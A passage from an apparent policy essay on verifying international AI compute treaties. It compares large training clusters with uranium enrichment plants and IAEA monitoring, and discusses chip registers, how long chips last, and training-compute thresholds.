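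National machines would also be good places to test the methods. Baker and colleagues call for pilot projects, and two friendly states could try rerunning parts of each other's training on Alps and JUPITER. Much less would be at stake than in a trial between American and Chinese companies. A trial between friendly states would show how well the methods work with honest operators, but not whether the methods would satisfy rivals.

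### The comparison with uranium enrichment

People who draft AI treaties have long borrowed from nuclear law. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), for example, took some of its principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The closest nuclear parallel to a large cluster is an enrichment plant, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. The same plant can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, much as the same chips can serve chatbot users or train a new model. Both kinds of facility need expensive equipment that few suppliers make, and inspectors can count what goes into them.

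The IAEA's record shows that states will accept close monitoring of nuclear plants. Scher and colleagues report that the agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Cameras and seals would work just as well in a data centre, but radiation sensors would not because, as Ansari points out, chips emit nothing that would reveal them at a border. A body verifying AI compute would have to rely more on serial numbers and sales records.

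The comparison is weaker for what the facilities produce. Physics fixes how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, whereas the compute needed for a dangerous model falls every year. Inspectors can weigh and lock up any undeclared uranium they find, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy, so a verifier must detect a forbidden training run before it ends. MIRI's draft has states update their chip registers every 90 days, which is as long as the training run in the examples above, so it also requires continuous monitoring at each site.

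AI chips typically work for only a few years, whereas enriched uranium stays usable for longer than any treaty will last. If a verifier tracks all new production, any undeclared stock from before the agreement will therefore gradually shrink as the chips wear out. Better training methods partly offset this advantage, since the surviving chips can do more each year.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues consider even one such failure unacceptable for superintelligence, which is why their limits are so low. A treaty that only required safety tests before developers released the largest models could tolerate a few exceptions and set its limit at 10²⁶ FLOP or higher. Satellites can find the clusters used for training runs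 that large, and few national programmes would need inspection.
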